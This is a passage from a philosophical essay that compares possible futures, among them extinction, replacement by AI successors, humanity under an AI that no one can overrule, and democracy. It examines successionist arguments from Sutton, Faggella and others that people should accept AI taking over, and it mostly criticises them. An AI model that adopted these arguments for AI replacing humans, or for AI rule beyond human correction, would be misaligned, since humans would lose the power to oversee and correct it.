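Many equivalence views rest on the idea that nobody is harmed by never existing. The philosopher Jonathan Glover tested this with an imaginary pill that makes everyone alive as well off as possible but infertile. Melinda Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, assigns wellbeing levels to the two outcomes. Without the pill, existing people are at 8 and a great many later people are at 10. With it, existing people are at 10 and nobody comes after them.

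Roberts responds to Jeff McMahan, who thinks that taking the pill would make things worse. Since everyone alive would benefit, he reasons that the people who never get to live must matter for their own sakes. Roberts agrees that they matter but denies that every loss they suffer matters. She suggests that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. The loss suffered by someone hit by a car can therefore count, but not the loss of someone who never exists because everybody took the pill.

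McMahan counters that almost everyone thinks it would be wrong, for the child's own sake, to create a child whose life would be nothing but misery. By the same reasoning, he argues, a happy child's interests should count in favour of creating it. Roberts replies that the miserable child exists in the world where it suffers, but the happy child doesn't exist in the world where it misses out. This distinction makes her position consistent but doesn't prove it right. She claims that McMahan can't explain why extinction is the worst outcome until he has ruled the distinction out.

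A simpler form of neutrality about new people leads to a contradiction. If creating a happy child is always exactly as good as not creating one, then a child with a wellbeing of 5 is exactly as good as no child, and so is the same child with a wellbeing of 10. It would follow that 5 is as good for the child as 10. Roberts limits her neutrality to cases where no available alternative would be better for the extra people because of an argument of this kind by the philosopher John Broome.

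Parfit raised a different objection, the non-identity problem. Suppose a government chooses a risky energy policy, and buried nuclear waste kills thousands of people centuries later. A different policy would have changed who met whom and when they had children, so the victims would never have been born. If their lives were worth living until the accident, the risky policy was not worse for any of them, yet it was clearly a bad choice. Parfit concluded that morality needs a principle about how many people live and how well, whoever they are. Roberts's condition allows a reply because it permits comparisons with a third option. If a later government had moved the waste after the victims were born, they would have been better off.

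People now alive might also lose far more to extinction than the 40 years each assumed earlier. Bostrom also assumed 40 years for each of the six billion people alive when he wrote, and thought the total loss broadly comparable to that from poverty, hunger and disease. But he saw at least a 1% chance that some of those people would live long enough to benefit from settling space, perhaps for billions of subjective years. For the loss to be that much larger, such a long life would have to stay valuable to the person living it. Bostrom concedes that extra money soon stops making people much happier, but he doubts that the same must be true of extra life and greater mental powers.

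If he is right, a person-affecting utilitarian also has an astronomically strong reason to avoid extinction, but not the same reason to accept delays in developing the technology. A 70-year-old who dies before it arrives misses out just as much as one who dies in a catastrophe. A total utilitarian would accept a long delay for a little more safety, but a person-affecting utilitarian would have to weigh the lower risk of catastrophe against the deaths from old age during the delay.

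### The value of humanity itself

People can believe that those who never exist lose nothing and still want humanity to continue. In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), Johann Frick contrasts two reasons for keeping humanity going: to maximise the number of happy lives, or to respond properly to humanity's "final value", meaning its value for its own sake. Frick compares humanity's final value with the value of natural wonders, great works of art and cultures. Similarly, many people feel that something valuable has gone when the last speaker of a language dies, even if her grandchildren get on well in another one.

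Fanciullo describes two related views. Samuel Scheffler believes that the value of humanity gives people reason to extend the chain of generations indefinitely, in conditions that let those generations flourish. Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard think that extinction would wrong people in the past who made great sacrifices for later generations, since those sacrifices are worthwhile only if the later generations exist and have lives worth living.

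Scheffler also argues that many of the things people care about depend on others carrying on after them, a point the writer Jonathan Schell anticipated in the 1980s. If everyone knew that the world would end in 50 years, a scientist might see no point in starting on a cure that would take a century, and many people might lose heart. Even someone with an equivalence view can accept this argument, because the harm falls on living people who know the end is coming. The argument is therefore no objection to a sudden extinction that nobody foresees.

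Fanciullo objects that nobody can say how much value humanity has beyond the lives of its members. Suppose 1,000 people will live in the future, and each life is worth either +1 or −1. If wellbeing is all that matters, their future is better than extinction when more than 500 of the lives are good. If humanity itself adds a value of only 1, this changes the result only when exactly 500 lives are good, so it hardly seems worth arguing about. If it adds 100, the future is better than extinction even with 451 good lives and 549 bad ones. Fanciullo can find no principled reason to choose 100 rather than 50 or 200.

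Defenders could say that wellbeing and humanity's own value are too different to measure on one scale. It may be that neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius and that they weren't exactly equal either, since one more paper by Einstein wouldn't have made him the greater. Similarly, a future in which slightly more people have bad lives than good ones might be neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly as good. Fanciullo replies that extinction would presumably be better if every life were slightly bad, so defenders still have to say at what point between 500 and 1,000 bad lives it becomes better.

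His argument is a fair objection to anyone who claims precision, but it also applies to a lot of ordinary moral thinking. Most people value both privacy and safety and can't say exactly how many burglaries would justify a camera in every street, but few would conclude from this that privacy has no value.

A more practical difficulty is that philosophers disagree about what "humanity" means, as Elizabeth Finneron-Burns observes in *‘Humanity’* (2024). If it means the biological species, future 2 (extinction with AI successors) destroys what Frick wants to preserve. If it means a culture or a community of reasoning beings, the successors might carry it on.

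### Priority to preventing suffering

Other philosophers think preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. Its implications for extinction depend on how much more. In a future with a trillion lives, for example, 95% might be happy and worth +1 each, while 5% are miserable and worth −1 each. If happiness and suffering count equally, this future is worth +900 billion. If suffering counts ten times as much, it is still worth +450 billion. An empty world is better only if suffering counts more than 19 times as much as happiness.

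On the strictest version, only suffering counts, and no future can be better than an empty world. David Benatar reaches a similar conclusion by arguing instead that the absence of pain is good even when nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone is there to miss it. Like most pro-extinctionists, he thinks humanity should end through people choosing not to have children, not through killing.

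Roberts rejects this kind of view by imagining a third child she could have had, whose life would have gone as well as possible and harmed nobody. She finds it very implausible that having the child would have made the world worse. Pessimists could answer that no real child has a life like that. Parfit accepted that pessimism was fairly plausible in earlier centuries, when so many lives were full of suffering, but he thought our successors would be able to prevent most suffering. That might satisfy someone who thinks suffering currently outweighs happiness, but not someone who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for a single life of agony.

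An apparent compromise is that happiness adds value only up to a limit, while suffering counts without limit. Parfit argued that this has absurd results. Suppose that happy lives can add at most 1,000 points in total, that a trillion people are enough to reach the limit, and that one person in a billion has a terrible life, which subtracts one point. A world of a trillion people contains 1,000 terrible lives and scores zero. A world of ten trillion contains 10,000 terrible lives and scores −9,000. The proportion of terrible lives is the same in both, yet the first world counts as neutral and the second as dreadful. A defender might accept this result because the larger world has 9,000 more people in agony, and other people's happiness does nothing to help them.

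### Futures worse than extinction

These views disagree about ordinary futures but mostly agree about sufficiently cruel ones. Fanciullo thinks extinction is clearly better than an endless future in which every life is miserable and there is no chance of improvement. On the total view, that future has a negative sum. Roberts can count the misery because the people who suffer exist in that future. Frick and Scheffler want humanity to flourish, so they needn't defend such a future either. Only someone who believes that the existence of human beings outweighs any amount of suffering would prefer it to extinction.

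David Althaus and Lukas Gloor use the term "s-risks" for outcomes with vastly more suffering than the Earth has seen so far. Future 4, permanent rule by a few, could become such an outcome if the rulers tormented a large population for millions of years. So could future 2, if the AI successors ran huge numbers of suffering minds for some purpose of their own. Suffering on this scale wouldn't require anyone to be sadistic, just as farmers who crowd animals into sheds usually aren't trying to hurt them.

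During the Cold War, people debated a similar question, whether it was better to be "red" or dead. McMahan (1986), in an essay on nuclear deterrence, objected that this greatly oversimplified the issue, because no policy decision was a choice between Soviet domination and nuclear war. The question also left out how long the domination would last. The Soviet Union collapsed five years after his essay, so choosing extinction to avoid Soviet rule would also have meant giving up everything that came after that rule ended. This kind of loss matters unless the oppressive regime lasts for most of the future or causes extraordinary suffering.

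Some people reply that permanent cruelty is too unlikely to affect the ranking. Its probability does matter to how futures 3 and 4 rank overall, since each covers both decent and cruel versions, but a low probability doesn't make a cruel future better than extinction if it happens. If extinction is worth 0, a decent permanent regime +20 and a cruel one −100, then on the total view permanent rule by a few is better than extinction when the chance of cruelty is below about 17%. If the cruel version is worth −2,000, because the rulers create many more victims or hurt them far more, that threshold falls to about 1%.

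So the reply works only if cruelty is unlikely enough to make up for how bad it would be. Bostrom gives great weight to a 1% chance of an astronomically good life for people alive now. Anyone who accepts that reasoning can't dismiss a 1% chance of astronomical suffering just because it is small. They could still argue that the true chance is much lower, perhaps because secure rulers would gain little from tormenting people forever. But that prediction about how rulers and AI systems behave would need its own evidence.

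### How the views rank the six futures

None of these philosophers ranked the six reference futures, so the table below is an inference from their views. It uses one simple version of each future:

- In futures 1 and 2, everyone alive dies early but painlessly. The AI successors in future 2 feel nothing, which leaves aside whether AI lives could count.
- Futures 3 to 6 contain the same number of people, and all their lives are worth living.
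- People alive today do equally well in futures 5 and 6, and somewhat worse in 3 and 4.
- Later generations have the most happiness and least suffering in future 6, followed by future 5. Futures 3 and 4 come last and are equally comfortable.

| Reference future | Total view | Person-affecting view | Humanity has value in itself | Ideal goods | Only suffering counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Extinction with nothing after | Joint 5th | Joint 5th | Last, perhaps tied with 2 | Last, perhaps tied with 2 | Joint 1st |
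| 2. Extinction with AI successors | Joint 5th | Joint 5th | No verdict | No verdict | Joint 1st |
| 3. Human survival under AI control | Joint 3rd | 3rd or 4th, no verdict on which | Joint 3rd | No verdict | Joint 5th |
| 4. Permanent rule by a few | Joint 3rd | 3rd or 4th, no verdict on which | Joint 3rd | No verdict | Joint 5th |
| 5. Democracy that stays as it is | 2nd | 1st or 2nd, no verdict on which | 2nd | No verdict | 4th |
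| 6. Democracy that can change course | 1st | 1st or 2nd, no verdict on which | 1st | 1st, if progress continues | 3rd |

The person-affecting view gives no reason to prefer future 5 or future 6 over the other, because people alive today do equally well in both, and after a few generations the two democracies would contain different people. Future 2's place in the column for humanity's own value depends on whether we count the successors as part of humanity. Supporters of ideal goods have to compare a free society that has stopped making progress with an unfree one that still makes discoveries, and Sidgwick's list doesn't specify how to weigh discovery against justice.

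Different facts would change the order. If the AI systems in future 3 helped people to settle thousands of galaxies and live happily there, while the citizens of future 5 stayed on Earth, AI control would rank far above the static democracy on the total view. If the rulers in future 4 made nearly everyone miserable, future 4 would rank last in every column except perhaps the one for ideal goods, where its rank would depend on how much weight supporters of that view give to misery.

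Some of the disagreements are about facts, such as how many people could live in the future, whether survivors of a catastrophe would rebuild, whether AI successors would feel anything, and how often permanent rulers would be cruel. Others are about value, such as whether a person who never exists has lost anything that counts, whether humanity matters apart from the lives of its members, and how much happiness could make up for a life of agony. People who argue over the meaning of "humanity" are usually arguing about what they want to preserve.

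If we learned that the survivors of a war that killed 99% of people could never rebuild, the total view's answer to Parfit's comparison would reverse. The person-affecting view gives the same answer whether extinction prevents a trillion good lives or ten.

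## Moral arguments about AI successors to humanity

The AI successors in the last table felt nothing, so on the total view future 2 was no better than an empty world. Some technologists think human extinction would be no great loss if the successors instead enjoyed their lives, formed friendships and proved theorems no human could follow. A few would count such an extinction as a success. Their view is called successionism, and its supporters defend it in quite different ways.

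### Children, heirs and worthy successors

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that robots would overtake people, and he saw them as humanity's offspring, who would inherit its culture instead of its genes. He later wrote that people should give these children every advantage and bow out once they can no longer contribute. The comparison with parenthood makes human extinction sound more ordinary than it would be. Most parents hope their children will outlive them, but a parent who dies at 90 leaves behind a world full of other people.

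The computer scientist Richard Sutton puts more weight on inevitability. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave an argument in four parts:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, so they will go on to build superintelligence.
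4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that AI systems, or people enhanced by AI, will take over from present-day humans. He treats how people feel about this as a separate matter. They can see the AI systems as offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified, and he encourages pride. According to Garrison Lovely's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), Sutton said in 2023 that people shouldn't resist the succession. In a 2015 talk, he asked whether, if AI killed us all, it would be so bad that humans weren't the final form of intelligent life.

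Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, sets stricter conditions than Sutton. His "worthy successor" is an AI so capable and morally valuable that people would want it, rather than humanity, to determine the future. It must have conscious experience and be able to keep developing new powers and forms of value. Faggella would therefore have to object if a company were about to release an AI that would outcompete humanity but probably feels nothing. Sutton's argument gives no reason to object, since it implies that some such system will arrive whatever the company does.

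### The public debate in 2026

On 28 May 2026, Vox published Sigal Samuel's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*, which brought Faggella's circle to a wide audience. Samuel had attended his invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, along with people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape American AI policy. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch now carrying it, and asked whether people should hand the flame to something that could carry it further. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel he would be okay with humans not surviving, because AI systems had learned from human text and so the human spirit would live on.

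Samuel considers the view highly influential, but some of her evidence is weaker than the symposium. She points to technology leaders who have praised or joked with effective accelerationists, who want to develop AI as fast as possible. Sam Altman's boast to the movement's founder, "you cannot outaccelerate me", shows that he wanted to look fast, not that he would accept extinction. The symposium can't show how common the view is among people who didn't attend, since those who did came to discuss worthy successors. In the *Wall Street Journal*, David Price called people with this view "cheerful apocalyptics", a name that Landymore repeats in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. In an extract in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Price describes theirs as a niche position with some influential believers, which seems about right.

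Elon Musk's position on AI successors has changed. In 2014, as Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recalls, he wrote that he hoped humans weren't just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and then has nothing left to do. In 2015, Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of "speciesism" because he didn't want digital minds to take over. By early 2026 Musk had given up that hope, and The News International's *Elon Musk* (2026) quotes him saying that humans are just a bootloader. Then, around the start of October, he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

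Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life on Earth* (2026) interprets the post as a wish for AI to trample humanity on its way to colonising the universe. That goes beyond what Musk wrote, since AI could spread through space while people survived on Earth, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) notes that he still has concerns about AI safety. But Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026) supports the harsher reading. It concludes from a long interview in February that Musk no longer seemed very concerned about whether humans survive, provided the AI systems are conscious and intelligent.

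A rare view can matter a lot if the people who hold it are building the technology. The writer Jasmine Sun said in an interview introduced by Zershaaneh Qureshi that so few people can build the most advanced AI that their personal beliefs may settle questions for everyone else. Suppose the human future is worth 100 without a new AI system and 105 with it, but the system might replace humanity. A developer who values replacement at 0 should accept up to about a 5% chance of it, while one who values it at 90 should accept up to about 33%. They could therefore make opposite decisions about releasing the same system even if they agreed on every technical fact.

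### The case for replacement

Setting aside inevitability, the best argument for welcoming AI successors goes roughly like this:

1. Wellbeing and achievement matter wherever they occur, whatever the body or machine.
2. AI successors could have far more of both than humans ever will.
3. So a future in which AI replaces humans could be better than one in which humans carry on.

The first premise is hard to reject outright. If surgeons gradually replaced your brain cells with chips and you felt exactly as before, your headaches would matter as much as they do now. Nina Panickssery, who opposes successionism in *Why I am not a successionist* (2025), agrees that a definition of moral value that required biological humans would be hard to justify.

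The conclusion, though, is only that replacement could be better than humans carrying on alone. Humans and AI systems could also coexist. If humans kept the Sun and AI systems took the rest of the Virgo Supercluster, the systems would give up about one star in ten trillion, by Bostrom's count. Anyone who wants as much wellbeing as possible therefore has a strong reason to create happy AI systems but almost no reason to let humanity die out in the process.

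Successionists could reply that human control is the real obstacle, because people who stayed in charge might confine AI systems to Earth or keep them as servants. This is a serious worry, given how people have treated other animals, but it supports giving conscious AI systems rights and a share of power, which wouldn't require human extinction. They could perhaps be fellow citizens in future 6, the democracy that can change course.

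Variety is another reason to keep both. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Alignment and succession* would be elated if an improved kind of forest existed somewhere, but wouldn't want it to replace every forest on Earth. The same commenter defends a modest successionism in which nobody tries to maximise a single quantity such as intelligence. For instance, a copy of an existing AI model might replace each human. That avoids some of the absurd results of maximising, but it would still leave the world with far less variety than it has now.

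A reader of Panickssery's essay suggests dividing space so that people with ordinary values get everything within a billion light years and people who want a transhuman civilisation get the rest. If civilisation can reach about 10 billion light years, as another reader thinks, the ordinary share is only about 0.1% of the reachable volume, so neither side would have much reason to object. But the division wouldn't settle every disagreement, since, as a third reader remarks, filling one part of the universe with vegans doesn't make up for filling another with factory farms.

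### Whether the successors would be conscious

The second premise depends heavily on consciousness. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander describes a bad case in which an AI built to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the rest of the galaxy into paperclips. Although the AI is highly intelligent, it has no experiences, so nobody is left to benefit from its intelligence. It makes no art, does science only to improve its methods, and erases the records of human history because they contain atoms it can use.

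Philosophers disagree about whether a computer could be conscious. Functionalists think that consciousness depends on what a system does, so the right program would produce it on any hardware. Others think it depends on being a living body with a metabolism to maintain. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues took a form of functionalism as a working assumption and drew up a list of indicators from scientific theories of consciousness. They found no strong candidates for consciousness among the AI systems of the time, but no obvious technical barrier to building systems that would meet the indicators. Anyone who doubts functionalism has little reason to rely on these findings. AI systems' own reports are also weak evidence, because a model trained on human writing can talk fluently about its feelings whether or not it has any.

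On the total view, even a small chance that AI successors would be conscious could greatly raise or lower their expected value, because they could be so numerous and could be either happy or miserable. Suppose the human future scores 100, and AI successors have a 5% chance of being conscious and happy (10,000), a 4% chance of being conscious and miserable (−10,000), and a 91% chance of having no experiences (0). Their expected score is 500 − 400 = 100, the same as for the human future. If the chance of misery is 5% instead, their expected score is zero, and nobody can currently estimate either chance to within one percentage point.

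Anyone who holds the total view therefore has a good reason to wait for better evidence. On Bostrom's reasoning about delay, waiting a thousand years would lose only about a millionth of the value of settled galaxies, and people could use the time to study consciousness before handing anything over. In a discussion on Olle Häggström's newsletter, one reader sees a very high risk that without superintelligence humanity will die out within a thousand years or end up in a dictatorship, and says this partly explains why he would take the gamble. If he is right, waiting is much riskier. That would justify some haste in building AI, but it is not an argument for building AI that replaces us.

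With everything else as in the earlier table, future 2's rank among the six futures would depend on what the successors feel, as follows.

| Standard | Successors feel nothing | Successors thrive and never suffer | Successors are miserable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Joint 5th | 1st, if they have more wellbeing in total than the people in future 6 | 6th |
| Person-affecting view | Joint 5th | Joint 5th | Joint 5th, or 6th if the successors' misery counts |
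| Only suffering counts | Joint 1st | Joint 1st | 6th, if they suffer more than the people in futures 3 and 4 |

On the person-affecting view, how well the AI successors' lives go hardly matters, because the people they kill lose just as much either way.

### What the successors would value

Even if AI successors were conscious, they could do very little that anyone would admire. Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism, describes it as faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. But nobody thinks the world would improve if brilliant fraudsters replaced less intelligent honest people. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, cites the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any ultimate goal, including making paperclips, is compatible with any level of intelligence. If the thesis is correct, we couldn't judge from the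 successors' superior intelligence whether their goals were worthwhile.

The researcher at Samuel's symposium was optimistic for a different reason, which is that AI systems learn from human text. This ensures that they know something about human values, but not that they are committed to them, just as a detective can spend years reading a murderer's letters without wanting to kill anyone.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, questioned the family comparison in *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018). People who imagine AI systems as our children picture them spreading through the universe and making their own strange kind of art. He thought it just as realistic to compare them with corporations. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe, pursuing its own strange equivalent of profit. Companies build AI systems, and they choose and train them partly for what customers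 will pay for, which is not how parents raise children. The corporate comparison therefore seems at least as apt as Moravec's.

### Whether it is inevitable, and whether that matters

Sutton's four steps look less certain when examined one at a time. Without a world government, it is hard to stop a technology, but countries have still restrained some. They agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and no country is known to have cloned a person. These were easier cases than AI because the chemicals had substitutes and cloning offers no military advantage.

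The fourth step is also less obvious than it sounds, because greater intelligence doesn't always bring greater power. Physicists don't run the world, and the cleverest person in a company is often not its boss. Sutton could answer that the gap between a superintelligence and a person would be more like the gap between a person and a chimpanzee, and chimpanzees live where humans let them. This reply is strong, but it depends on how large the gap becomes and on what the superintelligence wants.

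Even if he is right about all four, that wouldn't make replacement good. Death is inevitable too, and we don't conclude that it is good or that doctors should stop delaying it. But if humans were certain to be replaced, it would make sense to work on getting decent successors. Panickssery accepts this when extinction is nearly certain, but she rejects choosing replacement when humans could have survived.

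Sutton's advice not to resist is harder to defend on these grounds. If resistance can't change anything, the advice is pointless. But if resistance could delay succession by a century, billions of people might live out their lives in the meantime, and he would need another reason to tell them not to try.

### Partiality to one's own kind

In her main objection, Panickssery grants the successionists much of their theory. She prefers her own family to strangers with similar traits, and she would never sterilise or kill her relatives to replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people. She feels the same way about humanity. She doesn't claim that humans are therefore more valuable, just as parents who love their children don't claim to have the best children in the world.

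She would accept very gradual improvement in which each generation comes from the last and endorses the next, as when our ape ancestors evolved into humans. She contrasts this with a case in which chimpanzees farm llamas for meat until the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The llamas might run it better, but they would still have replaced the chimpanzees. She might even accept a faultless computer simulation of her descendants' evolution, as long as everyone along the way lived a full life.

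One commenter answers that he has a hardwired preference for hurting people who oppose him, which he works hard to suppress, so the fact that evolution gave us a preference can't justify acting on it. That's fair, but on reflection most people want to keep their love for their families, while few want to keep their vindictiveness. The same commenter suspects that people could come to love an AI successor more than they love other humans. If so, partiality might one day favour the successor.

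The appeal to family is also uncomfortable, because people have used loyalty to their own kind to defend racism. The limits on family loyalty help answer this objection. A parent may feed their own child first, but may not take another child's kidney because theirs needs one. On this model, people may refuse to build their own replacements and may protect themselves from being replaced, but they may not torture or enslave conscious AI systems that already exist. If those systems had a similar attachment to each other, they would be entitled to it too.

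Samuel reaches a related conclusion, but her argument is less convincing. She argues that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. Conscious AI systems would presumably be valuable to themselves too, so this doesn't settle whose survival should come first. She is more persuasive against those who want humans to stay exactly as they are. She points out that humans have always changed, even in the shape of their jaws after they took up farming, and that humanists need a view about which further changes to accept.

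### Rights and consent

Arguments from partiality depend on what people care about, but rights constrain even someone who doesn't care about humans at all. Most people think a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with her organs. If that is wrong, it is hard to see why an AI company may kill eight billion people to make room for a happier population. Someone can believe that the successors' world would be better and still think that nobody has the right to bring it about by killing everyone.

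Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks a passenger for permission to jump an opening bridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing the driver, the passenger and two family members. Häggström thinks the heads of AI companies are imposing a much larger risk on everyone and have asked almost nobody for permission.

He doesn't think medical consent can simply be extended to everyone on Earth. If every person had a veto, few large projects could go ahead, and if some people had no veto, they would bear risks they had refused. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He wrote in August 2025 that none of this existed.

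Consent would have to cover the accumulated risk, too. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would tolerate a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying a figure like that to each new model separately. If each release carried a 2% risk, humanity would probably be extinct after 35 releases.

A vote could legitimize some risks with AI, but it could hardly justify killing the people who voted against taking them. Arguments from rights and consent are therefore strongest against violent replacement, and much weaker against a future in which everyone freely decides to have no children and leaves the world to AI. Opponents of that future have to rely on partiality toward humans, the value of humanity itself, or doubts about the successors.

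### Who counts as a successionist

Émile Torres objects that the word "successionism" draws attention to a few outspoken people and obscures how many other views also end with posthumans replacing humans. For example, Bostrom's and Ord's definitions of humanity are broad enough to allow such a replacement, and transhumanists hope to upgrade people until little of their biology is left.

The conversation at Samuel's symposium gives Torres some support. Several attendees called themselves transhumanists or posthumanists. One of them, a biologist, wanted people to merge with AI and said only a select group would make it through the transformation. For everyone else, this would be hard to distinguish from replacement.

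These views still differ in important ways. Someone can think that some replacements wouldn't be catastrophes without recommending one, just as a doctor can think it reasonable for some patients to refuse treatment without wanting them to die. It also matters whether people choose to change or someone forces them to. A woman who replaces her failing organs one by one over two centuries may end up with no biological parts, but nobody has killed her. Torres is right that the label leaves such cases out. Calling them all human extinction would hide the difference between her and a victim of Alexander's paperclip maker.

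### Between welcome and refusal

Christiano's 2018 essay is one of the more careful attempts to say which AI successors would be acceptable. An aligned AI shares human goals or faithfully serves them. Christiano worked mostly on how to build one, but thought that an unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms might be a plausible fallback. He guessed that this would recover about 25% of the expected value lost by failing at alignment, but said further thought could move his estimate to zero or above 90%.

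He also counted an AI as a "good successor" only if he would rather give it control of the world than take a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. On a scale where extinction scores 0 and aligned AI scores 100, a good successor must score more than 90. His guess for unaligned AI in general comes to about 25, so he was open to some successors but thought a typical one would fall well short.

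So developers shouldn't hand over the future to whatever AI they build. Christiano wanted research into which unaligned systems would be good successors, partly to give humanity a better fallback if alignment failed. He also warned that sympathy is a poor guide, because an AI can evoke sympathy without deserving it. People who regularly talk to a charming chatbot are badly placed to judge whether its descendants should inherit the future.

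In his essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI* (2024), Joe Carlsmith asks how people should treat minds that may be both dangerous and morally important. He discusses Timothy Treadwell, who loved wild bears and spent many summers among them in Alaska until one killed and ate him. Carlsmith doesn't want people to be as trusting as Treadwell, but he thinks they can recognise the danger and still meet AI systems with gentleness and curiosity.

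The economist Robin Hanson suspects that much fear of AI is prejudice against beings who differ from us. Carlsmith takes the charge seriously, but he points out that AI systems that kill people and seize their world would be doing something wrong by ordinary standards, so we can object to what they do without objecting to their being different. He would also extend ordinary standards of tolerance and cooperation to AI systems, letting even those with strange goals pursue them peacefully.

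Carlsmith also raises a problem for people who want humans to stay in control. A common fear is that an AI with slightly wrong values would pursue them to such an extreme that the future would be nearly worthless. If small differences in values are that dangerous, differences between people should be dangerous too. Your neighbour, given unlimited power, might create a future that you would find nearly worthless. The fear therefore counts against futures run by humans as well, unless people can give a reason to trust the neighbour more than the AI, perhaps a shared capacity for pleasure, pain and sympathy.

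### Why the idea spreads

Jan Kulveit offers a psychological explanation for successionism in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). People who work on AI or read about it may find its dangers painful to think about. They can relieve this distress by adopting a story in which replacement by AI is desirable, heroic or inevitable. Kulveit expects cultural evolution to produce such stories and to spread the ones that comfort people best.

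His account is plausible, particularly for people whose careers depend on building the systems they fear. An engineer who can't bring herself to resign would find comfort in believing that her work is the next stage of cosmic evolution. But that comfort is little evidence about whether she is right. People also take comfort in believing, correctly, that doctors can cure most infections. Someone could just as easily attribute opposition to successionism to the fear of death.

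If Kulveit is right, the popularity of successionism among AI researchers is weak evidence for it, because many of them would be drawn to it even if it were false. They might still have good arguments. Knowing their motives doesn't help us answer whether the successors would be conscious, or whether a better world could justify replacing people who want to go on living.

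## Moral arguments about democracy, human control and permanence

Suppose that in 2200 an AI, which we will call the caretaker, governs the whole world. It has ended famine and cured most diseases, it settles disputes fairly, and it lets people choose their work, friends and religion. Nearly everyone is content. But nobody can overrule the caretaker or switch it off, and nobody ever will be able to. This is a pleasant version of future 3, human survival under AI control.

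If only wellbeing counts, the caretaker's world is better than a democracy whose citizens are slightly less healthy and happy. Many people would still object to it. Some think living under such a ruler is bad in itself, and others worry about what would happen if the caretaker made a mistake.

### A ruler nobody can overrule

Most adults wouldn't want a guardian to pick their career and their spouse, even if the guardian picked better than they would. That is a reason to value control over your own life, but the caretaker leaves people most of that control. It takes away their share in collective decisions. In a country with 50 million voters, one vote almost never decides an election, so a citizen who loses the right to vote loses very little influence over the government. If self-government is valuable in itself, that is probably because citizens have equal standing when they make the laws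 together, with nobody entitled to more say than anyone else.

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a different reason to object. On his account, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, which roughly means without having to respect the other's interests. An enslaved man with a kind master may never be whipped, but he lives as he likes only because the master allows it. Everyone under the caretaker is in a similar position. A democratic government interferes too, for example by collecting taxes, but citizens can challenge it in court and vote it out, which makes its power less arbitrary.

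Pettit's objection to the machine caretaker applies equally to future 4, permanent rule by a few, because a kind human dictator whom nobody could remove would dominate people just as much. Anyone who prefers the dictator to the machine must value human control for its own sake, even though nearly all humans would have no share in it. Human control and democracy are therefore separate criteria.

*Freedom, AI and God* (Luck 2025) defends the view that domination by a friendly super-AI might not be so bad. Religious belief offers some support for this. Many people believe in a God who could overrule any choice they make, and few of them think this makes their lives worse, because they trust God never to abuse the power. If engineers could prove that the AI would never act against people's interests, it would be hard to say why anyone should fear it.

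Nobody knows how to give such a proof, so the more practical objection is that people couldn't correct the caretaker's mistakes. Suppose a democracy scores 95 in every generation because its citizens quarrel and make some bad decisions. The caretaker scores 100 if it understands wellbeing correctly and 20 if it has got something important wrong. If a mistake would last forever, the democracy has the higher expected score whenever the chance of a mistake is above about 6%. But if people could overrule the caretaker, and corrected its mistake after ten generations out of a thousand, the caretaker would be the better choice even if a mistake were certain, because its average score would be 99.2.

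An AI more intelligent than people seems likely to notice its mistakes about facts, such as the side effects of a medicine, sooner than they would. The same does not seem likely for mistakes about what it should be trying to achieve. If the caretaker's only goal were contentment, it could put a sedative in the water supply and count the result as a success. It could also preserve its designers' errors. If well-meaning Europeans had built a caretaker in 1800, it would probably have kept wives under their husbands' legal authority and raised each generation to be content with that.

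Democracies don't always correct their mistakes either. Voters can ignore a problem for decades, especially if the victims are animals, foreigners or people not yet born. The argument from correction therefore supports future 6, the democracy that can change course, much more than future 5, where people's moral outlook stays close to today's.

Defenders of the caretaker can also reply that people have never really been in charge. Nobody decides the price of bread or which languages people will speak in a thousand years. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the example of farming, which spread without anyone choosing it for humanity. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they could feed more people from the same land. Their communities grew and tended to win fights over territory, until nearly all hunter-gatherers had moved away, died or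 taken up farming.

Pettit's supporters could answer that a drought or a market isn't a master, because there is nobody behind it with the power to interfere. The reply is still right that people have only partial control over their future, but that control has let governments ban child labour and leaded petrol. Under the caretaker, people could do such things only with its permission.

### How people could lose influence gradually

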